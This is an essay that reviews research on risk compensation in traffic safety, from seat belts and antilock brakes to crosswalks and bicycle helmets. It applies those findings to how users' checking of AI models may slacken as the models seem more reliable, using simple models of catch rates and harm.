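# Perceived and actual reliability: why people relax their checks on AI and other safety-relevant systems

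## Safety improvements and the behavior that offsets them

Risk compensation means taking less care, or more risk, because a situation seems safer. In the usual example, a driver whose new car stops in a shorter distance may follow the car ahead more closely, giving up some of the added safety to arrive sooner. Vrolix's (2006) literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes alone do not make driving safer, because the driver soon learns how much the stopping zone has shrunk and keeps leaving the same relative margin around it.

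A driver who never noticed that the brakes had improved would have no reason to follow the car ahead more closely. A driver who wrongly believed they had improved might do so anyway, and would then be in more danger than before. Whether behavior responds to safety itself or to the perception of it therefore matters for any system that people rely on and should also monitor, from cars to AI models. The *actual reliability* of such a system is how often it does its task correctly under the conditions of its use. Its *perceived reliability* is how often a user believes it does. *Calibration* is the agreement between the two.

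Road-safety researchers also use a wider term, behavioral adaptation, for any change in behavior that a safety measure causes, helpful or harmful. Risk compensation is the part that reduces the safety gain. Hedlund (2000) describes it as people "using up" the additional safety through riskier actions, and sets out conditions that make it likely. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, preferred the term "human behavior feedback" because "compensation" assumes an explanation for why people changed their driving, and researchers should first establish that they did.

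### Peltzman's price and Wilde's thermostat

The economist Sam Peltzman gave the idea its best-known form in 1975, in a study of the equipment that US regulators had required in new cars since the mid-1960s, such as seat belts, dual braking systems and energy-absorbing steering columns. In his model, as Vrolix explains it, a driver wants to stay alive but also wants "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and some recklessness. More intensity raises the probability of death, which discourages the driver from seeking it. Safety devices make that increase smaller. If the driver drove exactly as before, the risk of death would fall by the full amount that engineers had calculated. But people usually choose more of something they want when its drawbacks shrink, so the driver speeds up and cancels part of the reduction in risk.

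How much of the added safety a driver gives up by driving faster depends on the driver's preferences, which Peltzman's theory does not specify. The driver may well still end up safer than before, though less so than the engineers forecast. Pedestrians fare worse because they face the faster traffic without the protection of a padded dashboard. The theory does not require the faster driving to cancel the whole safety gain, but Peltzman estimated from US accident records for 1947 to 1972 that regulation had no effect on the highway death rate. He also estimated that it shifted accidents from drivers to pedestrians and increased property damage.

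In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, the psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982) argued that behavior should, in principle, completely offset safety improvements. He held that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk, which is the amount of danger people will accept in return for what an activity gives them. In his theory, drivers compare the risk they perceive with this target. They drive faster or drive more when the road feels safer than they require, and hold back when it feels more dangerous. The resulting accidents then affect, after some delay, how dangerous the road seems.

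Wilde's entry *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of workplace health, compares this loop to a thermostat. A slow heater lets the temperature swing up and down, but the average stays at the setting until someone changes it. On this view, better brakes and wider lanes are like a new heater, which leaves the setting unchanged. Only measures that make people want more safety can lower the accident rate for good. This rate counts accidents per hour on the road or per head of population. Wilde accepted that accidents per kilometer had fallen a great deal during the twentieth century, but held that people had used the gain to travel more and faster.

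A formula from Leonard Evans makes it easier to state where the two theories part. Let ΔS_eng be the percentage improvement in safety that would follow if nobody changed their behavior, and ΔS_act the improvement that does follow. Then

ΔS_act = (1 + f) × ΔS_eng

where f measures how users respond. At f = 0 the full gain arrives. At f = −1 the gain disappears, and below −1 the measure does harm. If engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 25 percent and f is −0.4, deaths fall by 15 percent. Wilde predicts an f close to −1 for every measure that leaves the target level of risk alone. Peltzman's theory leaves the value open, to be settled case by case. Similar arithmetic, with lost checking in place of faster driving, decides whether a more reliable AI system does less harm.

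### The evidence against complete offset

Later studies of American car-safety rules found some offset but a large net gain in safety. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended Peltzman's analysis to 1981 and added factors missing from his model, including the average weight of cars and the share of miles driven on rural roads. Regulation was associated with somewhat more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, as Peltzman had argued, but the increase was far too small to cancel the lives saved inside cars. They concluded that the engineering effects "appear to swamp the behavioural responses". Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that the evidence for complete offset did not hold up under reasonable changes to the statistical model. They estimated that the standards saved tens of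 thousands of lives during the 1970s.

Seat-belt laws allowed a further test, because researchers could compare states with and without them. William Evans and John Graham, whose 1991 study Vrolix summarizes, pooled traffic deaths from 50 states for 1975 to 1987 and controlled for unemployment and miles driven. The laws were associated with a fall of about 8 percent in deaths among car occupants. This matched what engineers had predicted for belts, so Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis. They did find signs of compensation. In states where police could enforce the belt law only after stopping a car for another offense, deaths rose by 3.4 percent among motorcyclists, 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists. Far fewer people die in these groups than inside cars, but the increases were among people whom the belts did not protect.

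Even that much compensation is disputed. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used measured rates of belt use in all US jurisdictions. It found that belt use reduced total deaths by less than the federal road-safety agency had estimated, but it found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers take more risks. A smaller reduction than forecast therefore does not prove compensation, because the forecast may have been too high. Leonard Evans put f for compulsory belts between −0.1 and 0.2.

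Other changes to a car draw a much larger response. In an experiment that Leonard Evans describes, drivers waited at a crossing on a private road and chose the last moment they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could switch the waiting car between normal and restricted acceleration. Normal acceleration gave drivers an extra half second of safety margin, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of it, about three quarters, by accepting shorter gaps.

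Some laboratory evidence also supports Wilde. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor put 70 people in a driving simulator twice, once behind slow traffic and once behind faster traffic that left less time to overtake. In the riskier condition the drivers made fewer dangerous overtakes and hit fewer cars, so they more than made up for the added danger. But the result is hard to interpret, because the drivers also went faster and followed more closely in that condition, and anyone behind faster traffic has less need to overtake. Hoyes and his co-authors also pointed out that the theory allows early responses to be too weak, exact or too strong, so any short-term finding would have fitted it.

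In an interview with Chicago Booth Review (2016), Peltzman called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He stood by the theory, and said that his critics accept an offsetting response and argue about its size in specific cases. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) reports that most tests found some offsetting behavior. But those tests used totals for whole countries, states, counties or cities, which cannot show whether the drivers who felt safer were the ones who drove faster.

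### Felt safety and real safety

Dieter Klebelsberg, a traffic psychologist at the University of Innsbruck, describes a model of subjective and objective safety in *A közlekedéspszichológia aktuális kutatási és alkalmazási problémái* (1986), a paper on current problems in his field. Subjective safety is the level of safety that a person perceives in a situation and acts on. Objective safety depends on physical conditions such as the grip of the road and the radius of a bend. Together they produce what he calls resulting safety. Driving suits the situation as long as objective safety is at least as high as subjective safety. When the two are equal, the driver has no margin left, and when subjective safety is higher, the driver exceeds the physical limit.

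In this model, what matters is the gap between real and felt safety, not the absolute level of either. An icy road that feels icy can leave a driver a larger safety margin than a dry road that feels perfect. A safety measure therefore delivers its full benefit only if people feel no safer than before. The benefit shrinks as felt safety rises and disappears once felt safety has risen as much as real safety. If felt safety rises further, the measure does net harm. Vrolix gives the example of a road junction where planners improve the view. Drivers feel safer, approach faster, and may have more accidents.

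People can also start to feel safer without any safety improvement. According to Klebelsberg, new drivers are in the most danger when they first stop thinking of themselves as beginners. They have had no trouble so far and conclude that they can relax, although their nervousness had kept them out of trouble.

In Swedish research that Klebelsberg cites, winter tires with metal studs improved safety on icy roads but reduced it on dry ones. Drivers with studded tires took icy roads faster than drivers without them, but the extra grip more than made up for the extra speed. On dry roads, they were less safe because they did not slow down to allow for the studs. Painted crosswalks seem to have done worse. Leonard Evans reports a five-year comparison of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crosswalks, in which cars hit 177 pedestrians at the marked ones and 31 at the unmarked ones. More people used the marked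 crosswalks, but even after allowing for this, the accident rate there was about twice as high. Klebelsberg and Evans both attribute the difference to a sense of security that the paint did not justify. Their explanation is plausible, but they infer that sense of security from the accidents.

Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 had the opposite effect. Drivers expected danger and took great care, and deaths and injuries fell sharply. Vrolix notes that accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Wilde explains that road users became less careful once they found out that the roads were less dangerous than they had thought.

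The best direct evidence comes from a study of face masks rather than traffic. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud et al., 2023) measured perceived risk as well as behavior. In Paris in 2021, experimenters with or without a surgical mask stopped pedestrians to ask for directions, and an observer recorded how close each pedestrian came. Across more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians came 1 to 4 centimeters closer when the experimenter wore a mask. They were also 24 to 29 percentage points more likely to think the risk of infection was low. Among those who thought so because of the mask, it reduced distance by 4 to 15 centimeters. Only a quarter of the pedestrians answered the question about risk, so the main analysis filled in the missing answers statistically. Using only the answers given led to the same conclusions.

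In a second experiment, 64 people in virtual reality approached a masked character 12 to 18 percent more closely on average. For participants whose estimate of the risk did not change with the mask, the predicted change in distance was indistinguishable from zero. The experimenters varied the mask but not participants' beliefs about it, so people who trust masks may also differ from others in ways that affect distance. Still, this is the pattern to expect if people respond to perceived safety. The offset was only partial. Aranguren and colleagues calculated that the mask's protection would outweigh the loss of distance even if a mask only halved the risk and people came 15 centimeters closer.

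Wilde's theory is useful here, despite its trouble with complete offset. The ILO Encyclopaedia entry says that actual risk can differ from the target level for long only if people consistently overestimate or underestimate it, just as a thermometer that always reads too low leaves a house too warm. Road users can correct their estimates after accidents and near misses, but users of other systems may get much less of this feedback.

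### From reliability to harm

These findings support the view that a system's actual reliability affects harm partly through people's beliefs about it. People can't observe reliability directly, so they judge it from signals such as a published figure, the feel of the brakes or a long run without trouble. This perceived reliability affects how much care they take (oversight) and how much they use the system (exposure). Harm depends on both, and on the system's *failure rate*, the share of uses in which it gets the task wrong, whether or not anyone notices.

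*Exposure* is how much people use a system and how high the stakes are when they do. It is easy to overlook because people can be as careful as ever on each occasion and still come to more harm by using the system more. Wilde's theory allows for this. Hoyes and colleagues distinguish three responses to a change in risk: people can adjust how they drive, switch to another form of transport, or stay at home. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Wilde imagines a cigarette that is half as deadly. In his example, smokers smoke twice as many, fewer of them quit, and more non-smokers start.

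The chain can fail at any link. People may see no sign of a real improvement, or may see signs of one that never happened. Perception is also only one influence on how careful people are. A tired or hurried person may skip a check even on a system they do not trust at all.

With AI systems, the counterpart of the driver's caution is *oversight*, which is what people do to find and correct a system's failures: reading its output, testing it, monitoring it, approving its actions or interrupting it. The *catch rate* is the share of failures that people find this way before they do harm. A *visible failure* produces an obvious sign, such as an error message or a failed test, while a *silent failure* looks like a success unless someone checks. Users who check less see fewer silent failures, so they may keep believing that the system is more reliable than it is.

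## When people notice a safety improvement and when they respond

Drivers in one experiment gave up about three quarters of the safety margin that better acceleration allowed them, but seat-belt laws seem to have changed driving little or not at all. Drivers knew about both changes. Road-safety researchers have listed conditions that might explain such differences, starting with whether people notice the change.

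### What a response depends on

Hedlund named four factors that make risk compensation more or less likely: visibility, effect, motivation and control. Vrolix explains visibility as how readily people notice the measure. Drivers can feel improved brakes and studded tires as they drive, but not the protective beams inside their car doors, which most do not know exist. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Leonard Evans puts the response to these beams very close to zero.

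Effect is what the measure changes, physically or mentally, for its user. A motorcyclist may find a helmet uncomfortable, and better brakes make a car easier to drive. Either may also make people feel safer, some much more than others.

Motivation is whether people want something that the added safety would let them have. They often do, because a faster trip benefits them immediately, while the safety they give up for it is hard to perceive. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* illustrates how hard such changes are to perceive with an accident whose likelihood falls from once in 100 years to once in 150. In Israel, traffic engineers made green lights flash before they turned amber, to help drivers decide whether to stop. Crashes increased, and Vrolix reports that some drivers apparently used the warning to speed up and get through.

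Control is how much freedom people have to change what they do. Drivers have a lot of control because the police enforce few traffic laws rigorously. But a driver in a solid line of cars cannot go faster, however good the car's brakes are.

Hedlund expects no compensation if any one of the four is missing, but his index does not predict how much there will be when all four are present. An expert group of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, drew up a similar list in 1990. Pfafferott writes in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* that the group held that drivers must perceive the effect of a measure "or at least be informed about it". So people can respond to an improvement they have never felt if someone tells them about it.

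In 2004, Rune Elvik set out six conditions adapted from earlier work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen. Four of them add to Hedlund's conditions, and the other two largely repeat his requirements that people notice the measure and that they gain something by changing their behavior.

People compensate more if they were already being careful about the hazard that the measure reduces. Drivers who slow down because a road is narrow, for example, can speed up again when engineers widen it. Ward and Wilde saw this in 1996 at an unguarded railway crossing, in a study that Vrolix describes. Drivers approached the crossing faster after the view along the track was improved, and the better view brought no demonstrable gain in safety. Local residents said that the crossing felt safer. At a second crossing, where the view stayed the same, drivers' behaviour did not change.

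Elvik also expected people to respond more when the engineering effect is large, for example when a change lets drivers see much farther. If he is right, people respond most strongly to the most promising measures. He expected a stronger response, too, when an accident would do less material damage, which depends largely on vehicle size.

His remaining condition is that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make injuries less severe. Lund and O'Neill had suggested the reason in 1986. A change that makes a crash less likely often gives drivers direct and immediate feedback because the car handles differently, while a change that protects them in a crash usually gives them none. Antilock brakes and airbags are useful to compare because they spread through the car fleet at around the same time, but only the brakes affect how a car drives.

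### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the car does not skid and the driver can still steer. They did well on test tracks. Leonard Evans cites a forecast that they would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes if every car in Germany had them.

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) studied whether drivers would cancel this gain. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars that were identical except that some had antilock brakes, so the results cannot be due to reckless drivers choosing the better-equipped cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

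The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Vrolix reports that their drivers went faster, took curves more sharply, kept less accurately to their lanes, braked very hard more often and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In another year of records, the two groups had accidents at the same rate and of the same severity, but the taxis with antilock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Leonard Evans suggests that these drivers had become less cautious on snow and ice than the brakes justified. He also notes that the additional crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm, though by less than engineers had expected.

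Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which the drivers compensated. For example, the drivers paid less attention because they felt safer, and they overestimated their safety in certain conditions.

In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed 213 taxis on their way to the airport and matched the recordings to questionnaires from the drivers. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead at an average gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. Taxis with antilock brakes were no faster, but dense traffic may have kept drivers from choosing their own speed. The study did not assign the brakes at random, so the two groups of drivers may have differed in other ways. The researchers concluded that drivers compensate more for antilock brakes than for airbags, as Elvik's condition predicts.

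Neither taxi study varied what drivers knew about their brakes, but a 1993 experiment by Grant and Smiley with 81 Canadian drivers came closer. According to Vrolix, drivers who had been shown the extra control that antilock brakes provide took a curve faster, accelerated faster and pressed the brake pedal harder than drivers who had not. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that drivers who had practiced with antilock brakes on a wet surface chose a slightly higher speed, so they needed the same distance for an emergency stop as drivers with standard brakes.

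According to researchers at the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, the experiment's comparison group received no explanation and also drove a car with conventional brakes. If so, the groups differed both in their brakes and in what they knew about them, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. This makes the result weaker evidence for the noticing condition than it would be if the groups had differed only in what they had seen.

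NHTSA then looked for the same behavior on public roads and did not find it. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) measured the speed of passing cars with a laser gun at several sites in Ohio and used license plates to identify which cars had antilock brakes. Cars with the brakes were a little faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant on wet or dry roads. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002), drivers borrowed an instrumented car for one month with antilock brakes and one month without them. The brakes made no significant difference to speed, following distance, acceleration, steering or passing. The instruments did detect differences between younger and older drivers, so they were sensitive enough to pick up some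 differences in driving.

Mazzae and her co-authors concluded in 2001 that drivers do not adapt to antilock brakes in "real world" driving. Another reading is that many of these drivers did not know about their brakes. In a 1998 national telephone survey by NHTSA, many people did not know what antilock brakes did, when they worked or even whether their own car had them. Drivers also can't notice the brakes working until they brake hard, which they may rarely do on an ordinary trip. Taxi drivers spend all day in traffic, so they have more chances to feel the brakes work, though they also have more reason to hurry. Grant and Smiley's drivers had just had a demonstration. The noticing condition would explain why these groups responded and ordinary drivers did not. This is a guess, though, because neither NHTSA study compared drivers who knew about their brakes with drivers who did not. There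 is also some evidence against it in the survey, where owners of cars with antilock brakes tended to have more confidence in them than other people did.

Accident records do not settle whether antilock brakes lead people to drive faster. An early NHTSA analysis found that the brakes reduced fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads by 24 percent, but that fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road rose by 28 percent. Faster driving could explain the increase, but so could confusion about how the brakes work. In one of the first accidents involving antilock brakes, a police officer in a high-speed chase felt the unfamiliar vibration and took his foot off the pedal. When NHTSA repeated the analysis in 2000 with newer cars, the brakes seemed to prevent run-off-road crashes.

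### Airbags and seat belts

Several American studies from the 1990s, which Vrolix reviews, suggest that airbags changed how some people drove. A driver gets no feedback from an airbag until it inflates, so these findings are evidence against the idea that people compensate only for what they can feel.

Hoffer and Millner looked at 21 car models that got a driver's airbag as standard equipment in the 1991 model year. They compared each model's insurance claims with the average for other cars, before and after the change. Relative to that average, injury claims became more frequent for 16 models, and claims for damage to the car became more frequent for 18. Peterson and Hoffer found the same pattern in a set of 87 models.

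In 1995 Peterson and colleagues extended the claims data to 1993 and found a less consistent pattern. Claims rose when airbags arrived in two of the four year-to-year comparisons and did not change in the other two. They also examined fatal accidents in Virginia in 1993. Drivers of cars with airbags had started an unusually large share of the crashes, and the airbags had not made single-car crashes less dangerous for them. The researchers concluded that people drove these cars more aggressively, enough to offset the benefit to the driver and put others at greater risk.

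This evidence is weaker than that from Munich, partly because nobody in these studies observed the driving itself. An inflating airbag can cause minor injuries, which would raise injury claims even if nobody drove differently, though it would not explain the rise in claims for damage to the car. A model's buyers may also change from year to year, and people who buy a car for its airbag may drive differently from those who bought the older version. When Harless and Hoffer returned to the question in 2003, they found stronger support for offsetting behavior in response to studded tires and to weather or lighting that affects the chance of a crash. For measures that only reduce injury, the evidence was weak or absent.

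If Peterson is right, his result is still consistent with Hedlund's first factor. Drivers cannot feel an airbag, but they can know they have one because car makers advertise airbags and dealers mention them. The result would contradict Elvik's expectation that people respond less to measures of this kind, and the idea that people must feel an improvement before they respond to it.

Drivers, by contrast, can hardly fail to notice seat belts, and Leonard Evans thought belts were almost certain to change their behavior at least slightly. But most of the evidence he trusts shows only a very small change, so noticing a safety measure is not enough to produce a large response.

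A few experiments suggest that people respond to seat belts mainly when they have recently driven without one. In Streff and Geller's go-kart experiment, the drivers who sped up were those who first drove without a belt and then put one on. In the Netherlands, Janssen compared habitual belt wearers with habitual non-wearers on a 105-kilometer freeway route. The non-wearers drove faster when he had them wear belts, and in a follow-up they were also more likely to follow other cars closely. But Leonard Evans cites a test-track study in which drivers switched between driving with and without a belt, in either order, and showed no systematic change in speed. If recent experience without a safety measure does matter, comparing people who have always had the measure with people who have never had it will miss part of the response.

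### Street lights and painted crosswalks

Road lighting is easy to notice and benefits drivers continuously, so it meets Hedlund's conditions about as well as any measure. Vrolix summarizes a study by Assum and colleagues of lighting on a stretch of Norwegian road. Radar recorded the speed of 273,780 vehicles over three weeks before the lights were installed and four weeks after. For comparison, the researchers used daytime traffic on the same road and nighttime traffic on an adjacent unlit stretch.

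After the lights came on, average speed rose on straight sections and in curves. Drivers reported being somewhat less alert on lit roads than on unlit ones. Video recordings supported their reports, showing that cars drifted further within their lanes before drivers corrected course. Drivers therefore paid less attention as well as driving faster, which matters for oversight of AI systems because relaxing there usually means paying less attention.

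Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, draws a similar response. Rudin-Brown and Parker had 18 drivers follow another car around a test track and press the brake whenever its brake lights came on. With the system on, the drivers reacted more slowly and responded in time about a third less often.

A review by Elvik found that lighting a previously dark road still reduced fatal accidents in darkness by 64 percent on average and injury accidents by 28 percent. These figures come from real roads, so they already include the effects of any extra speed and inattention the lights caused. However, accidents went up in about a fifth of the estimates.

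A painted crosswalk is just as easy to notice, but the paint does not physically protect anyone. In the five-year comparison of 800 crosswalks in San Diego, a false sense of security seemed to double the accident rate at the marked ones. The comparison adjusted for how many people used each kind of crosswalk, but not for differences in who they were. If children and older people prefer marked crosswalks, more of them will be hit there even if the paint makes nobody careless.

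Later studies controlled for more of these differences. Zegeer and colleagues matched 1,000 marked crosswalks with 1,000 unmarked ones in 30 American cities, all without signals or stop signs, and adjusted for the number of vehicles and pedestrians. On two-lane roads the markings made no significant difference. On wider roads with more than 10,000 vehicles a day, marked crosswalks had more crashes, and the gap grew as traffic increased. Koepsell and colleagues reduced differences in age by studying only pedestrians aged 65 or older, in six cities in Washington and California. Cars were about three times as likely to hit them at a marked crosswalk as at an unmarked one where there was no signal or stop sign, but the markings made no difference where there was one.

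Paint presumably reassures pedestrians equally on two-lane and wider roads, so reassurance cannot fully explain why the harm differs between them. Zegeer and colleagues found the largest difference in crashes where one driver stops for a pedestrian and a second driver, in the next lane, does not. A pedestrian who trusts the markings may stop looking once the first car has stopped. On a road with one lane in each direction, there is no second car coming from that side. If this is right, unjustified trust does harm only where further checking would have revealed a danger. But Zegeer and colleagues, too, inferred pedestrians' beliefs from accidents.

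### The helmet experiment

None of these studies contradicts Hedlund's first rule, that people do not respond to protection they are unaware of. Gamble and Walker (2016) challenged it directly in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*. They told 80 people at the University of Bath that a head-mounted camera would track their eye movements while they answered questions and played a computer game. Of these, 39 wore the camera on a bicycle helmet and 41 wore it on a baseball cap. The camera recorded nothing, and the experimenters presented the helmet only as a mount for the camera.

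In the game, players earned pretend money with each pump of air into a balloon on the screen. They could bank the money at any time, but lost it if the balloon burst, which happened at a random point between the first pump and the 128th. Each person played 30 rounds, and the measure of risk taking was the average number of pumps in rounds where the balloon did not burst. Helmet wearers averaged 40.4 pumps and cap wearers 31.1. Helmet wearers also scored higher on a questionnaire about the desire for thrills and new experiences, with 23.2 out of 40 against 18.8 for cap wearers. The two groups did not differ in anxiety.

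A helmet cannot protect anyone from losing pretend money, so Gamble and Walker proposed that it had unconsciously reminded people of safety, which made them more willing to take risks of any kind. If so, people could compensate for protection they were not thinking about, even in activities where it doesn't help them.

In *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, Radun and Lajunen objected that the experimenters knew which result they were looking for. The experimenters spent time with each participant, fitting the headgear and pretending to calibrate the camera, and could have conveyed their expectations without meaning to. Gamble and Walker did not report how they recruited people. If the participants were students at the university, some may have known of Walker's well-publicized earlier research on helmets and guessed the study's purpose. Radun and Lajunen also found it odd that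 the helmet had a larger effect on the questionnaire, which measures a stable personality trait, than on the game. They acknowledged that nobody can tell afterwards whether the experimenters influenced the result.

The experiment also has a problem as a test of noticing. The participants did not know that the study concerned the helmet, but they presumably knew they were wearing one. Hedlund's rule concerns safety measures that people are unaware of, such as the beams in a car door.

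Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, repeated the procedure in Germany with 40 people and a different game. In each of 240 rounds, players chose between two gambles that both paid 5.5 cents on average. One always paid either 11 cents or nothing. The other varied in how much safer it was, and the safest version paid either 5 or 6 cents. All players wore a cap of electrodes that recorded brain activity, and half also wore a helmet over it.

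Helmet wearers did not take more risks overall than the other participants. They chose the riskiest gamble about half the time whatever the alternative was, while the others chose it less often when the alternative was safer. The difference was clearest when the alternative was the safest gamble. Helmet wearers then took the riskiest option in 49 percent of rounds and the others in 26 percent. The helmet group also had weaker activity in a brain rhythm that Schmidt and colleagues treat as a sign of cognitive control, the monitoring of one's own actions and their results, but the rhythm's strength did not predict how often a person took the risky gamble. The earlier difference on the thrill-seeking questionnaire did not reappear.

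Schmidt and colleagues also asked participants how secure they had felt, on a scale from 1 to 10. Helmet wearers averaged 8.7 and the others 9.0, a difference well within chance. There is no sign that any effect of the helmet on their choices came from making them feel safer. The study blinded only the participants, so Radun and Lajunen's main objection applies to it as well. The comparison group also wore no headgear apart from the electrodes, so the helmet's weight or discomfort could have affected the results.

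Other helmet research gives no clearer support for a general effect. The Psychonomic Society's *Safety Helmets* describes an experiment on judging distances in which people wearing helmets did not compensate when the targets were threatening. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews studies of real cyclists. Some found that helmets had no effect on speed, while another found that men rode faster with one and women did not. Gamble and Walker themselves discuss an experiment by Fyhri and Phillips in which people rode down a steep hill with and without a helmet. Regular helmet users took fewer risks without one, but people who did not normally wear a helmet did not speed up when they put one on. The regular users knew they were riding without their usual protection, so the result fits Hedlund's rule better than it fits unconscious priming.

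The claim that people must notice a safety improvement before they respond to it therefore holds up reasonably well. None of these studies convincingly shows people compensating for an improvement they had no way of knowing about. The support is mostly indirect, however, because researchers rarely recorded what people knew, and it is easy to defend the claim afterwards by supposing that drivers who did not respond had not noticed. People also don't need to feel an improvement to notice it. Drivers can respond to a demonstration on a test track, and they may have responded to airbags just because they knew the airbags were there.

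This suggests that if a developer halves an AI model's failure rate without telling anyone, users should not immediately change how carefully they check its output. They would first have to learn of the improvement, by experience or from someone else. An announcement could make them check less straight away, even if the model had not improved.

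## How much lost checking cancels a reliability gain

Suppose users do learn that an AI model has improved, and they check its output less. Whether the improvement still reduces harm depends on how much less they check and how much more they use the model. Expected harm is the product of four quantities:

expected harm = uses × failure rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per uncaught failure

A developer who makes the model more reliable changes only the failure rate. Users influence the other three through their oversight and exposure.

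If a model fails in 5 percent of uses and its user catches 90 percent of the failures, 100 uses produce five failures on average, and 0.5 get through. If the failure rate drops to 1 percent and the user stays just as careful, only 0.1 get through. But if the user's catch rate falls to 50 percent, the number returns to 0.5, which cancels the gain. If the user also starts using the model twice as often, a drop to 75 percent is enough to cancel the gain, because 200 uses produce two failures and a quarter of them get through.

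The general break-even condition, with N for the number of uses, q for the failure rate and c for the catch rate, is

1 − c₁ = (1 − c₀) × (N₀q₀ / N₁q₁)

where 0 marks the values before the improvement and 1 the values after it. In other words, the gain disappears once the share of failures that the user misses has grown by the same factor by which the number of failures has shrunk. Smaller losses of care cancel part of the gain. At a catch rate of 70 percent and unchanged use, 0.3 failures would get through, so harm would fall by 40 percent instead of 80, and f in Leonard Evans's formula would be −0.5.

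Higher stakes affect the break-even catch rate in the same way as more frequent use. If people give the improved model tasks where an uncaught failure does twice the damage, the break-even rate is again 75 percent. Drivers may do something similar. Vrolix mentions a 1982 suggestion by Orr that people use up the safety of better cars in ways other than speeding up, such as driving more in dangerous weather, driving tired or drunk, or letting teenagers drive.

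Careful users can lose the gain most easily. Someone who catches 98 percent of failures loses all of it if their catch rate slips to 90 percent. Someone who catches fewer than 80 percent cannot lose all of it by checking less, provided they use the model as before. Even if they stop checking, only 1 percent of uses will go wrong, and more than 1 percent went wrong before the model improved, despite their checks.

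### Choosing how much to check

These catch rates are arbitrary, and what people actually catch when they supervise AI agents has to be measured. But a simple model can illustrate how far a catch rate might fall if users weigh the effort of checking against the harm it prevents.

Let the loss from one uncaught failure be 1, and let checking cost 0.03c² per use. Catching half of all failures then costs 0.0075 and catching all of them costs 0.03, so each further failure is harder to catch than the last. A user who believes that the failure rate is b expects a total cost of

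b(1 − c) + 0.03c²

per use. Raising the catch rate slightly saves b and costs 0.06c for each unit of increase. The user stops where the two are equal, at c = b/0.06, or at 1 if the believed failure rate is 6 percent or more. The table gives the results for four cases. Total cost is what the user really bears, so it depends on the true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Believed failure rate | Catch rate | Uncaught failures, as a share of uses | Cost of checking | Total cost |
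|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 83% | 0.83% | 0.0208 | 0.0292 |
| 4% | 4% | 67% | 1.33% | 0.0133 | 0.0267 |
| 1% | 1% | 17% | 0.83% | 0.0008 | 0.0092 |
| 4% | 1% | 17% | 3.33% | 0.0008 | 0.0342 |

When the failure rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent and the user knows it, exactly as many failures get through as before. However, the combined burden of uncaught failures and checking falls by more than two thirds, because the user now puts very little effort into checking. Counting only uncaught failures would leave out this benefit.

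The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers used. In this model, uncaught failures are most common when the failure rate is 3 percent and less common at higher or lower rates, so an improvement from 5 to 4 percent lets more failures through. The user is still better off, because doing fewer checks benefits them more than the additional failures harm them.

This last result holds well beyond the model. After an improvement, the user could keep checking as before, which would take the same effort and let fewer failures through. If they are right about the failure rate and choose to check less, they must prefer the result to checking as before, which was already better than their old situation. Accurate compensation therefore cannot leave the user worse off overall, as long as they bear the losses themselves and nothing else changes. Vrolix likewise calls drivers' offsetting behavior "not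 irrational".

The economist Kip Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, gives a more general version. He makes the probability of an accident, p, depend on a person's own effort, e, and on how strict the safety regulation is, which can be written r. An accident costs z, and effort costs v(e). The person adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it saves. When regulation becomes stricter, effort changes by

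de/dr = −p_er z / (p_ee z + v_ee)

Here p_er measures how much less useful effort becomes as regulation increases. If it is positive, as economists usually assume, effort falls. The denominator measures how quickly additional effort becomes less effective and more burdensome. When it is large, people change their effort only a little.

Viscusi concludes that theory predicts less care, but that the accident risk can exceed its level without the regulation only under strong assumptions about how the risk and the burden of effort change. The checking model makes such assumptions. In that model, a small improvement increases uncaught failures only while the user catches more than half of all failures. If checking were ten times as burdensome, the user would already catch few failures before the improvement, and cutting the failure rate from 5 to 4 percent would reduce uncaught failures from 4.6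 to 3.7 percent of uses.

Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, used a model of expected accident losses to work out when offsetting behavior more than cancels the benefit of a safety policy. He found that the offset is relatively larger for people who are more averse to risk, because they have more precautions to give up.

### Overestimating the improvement

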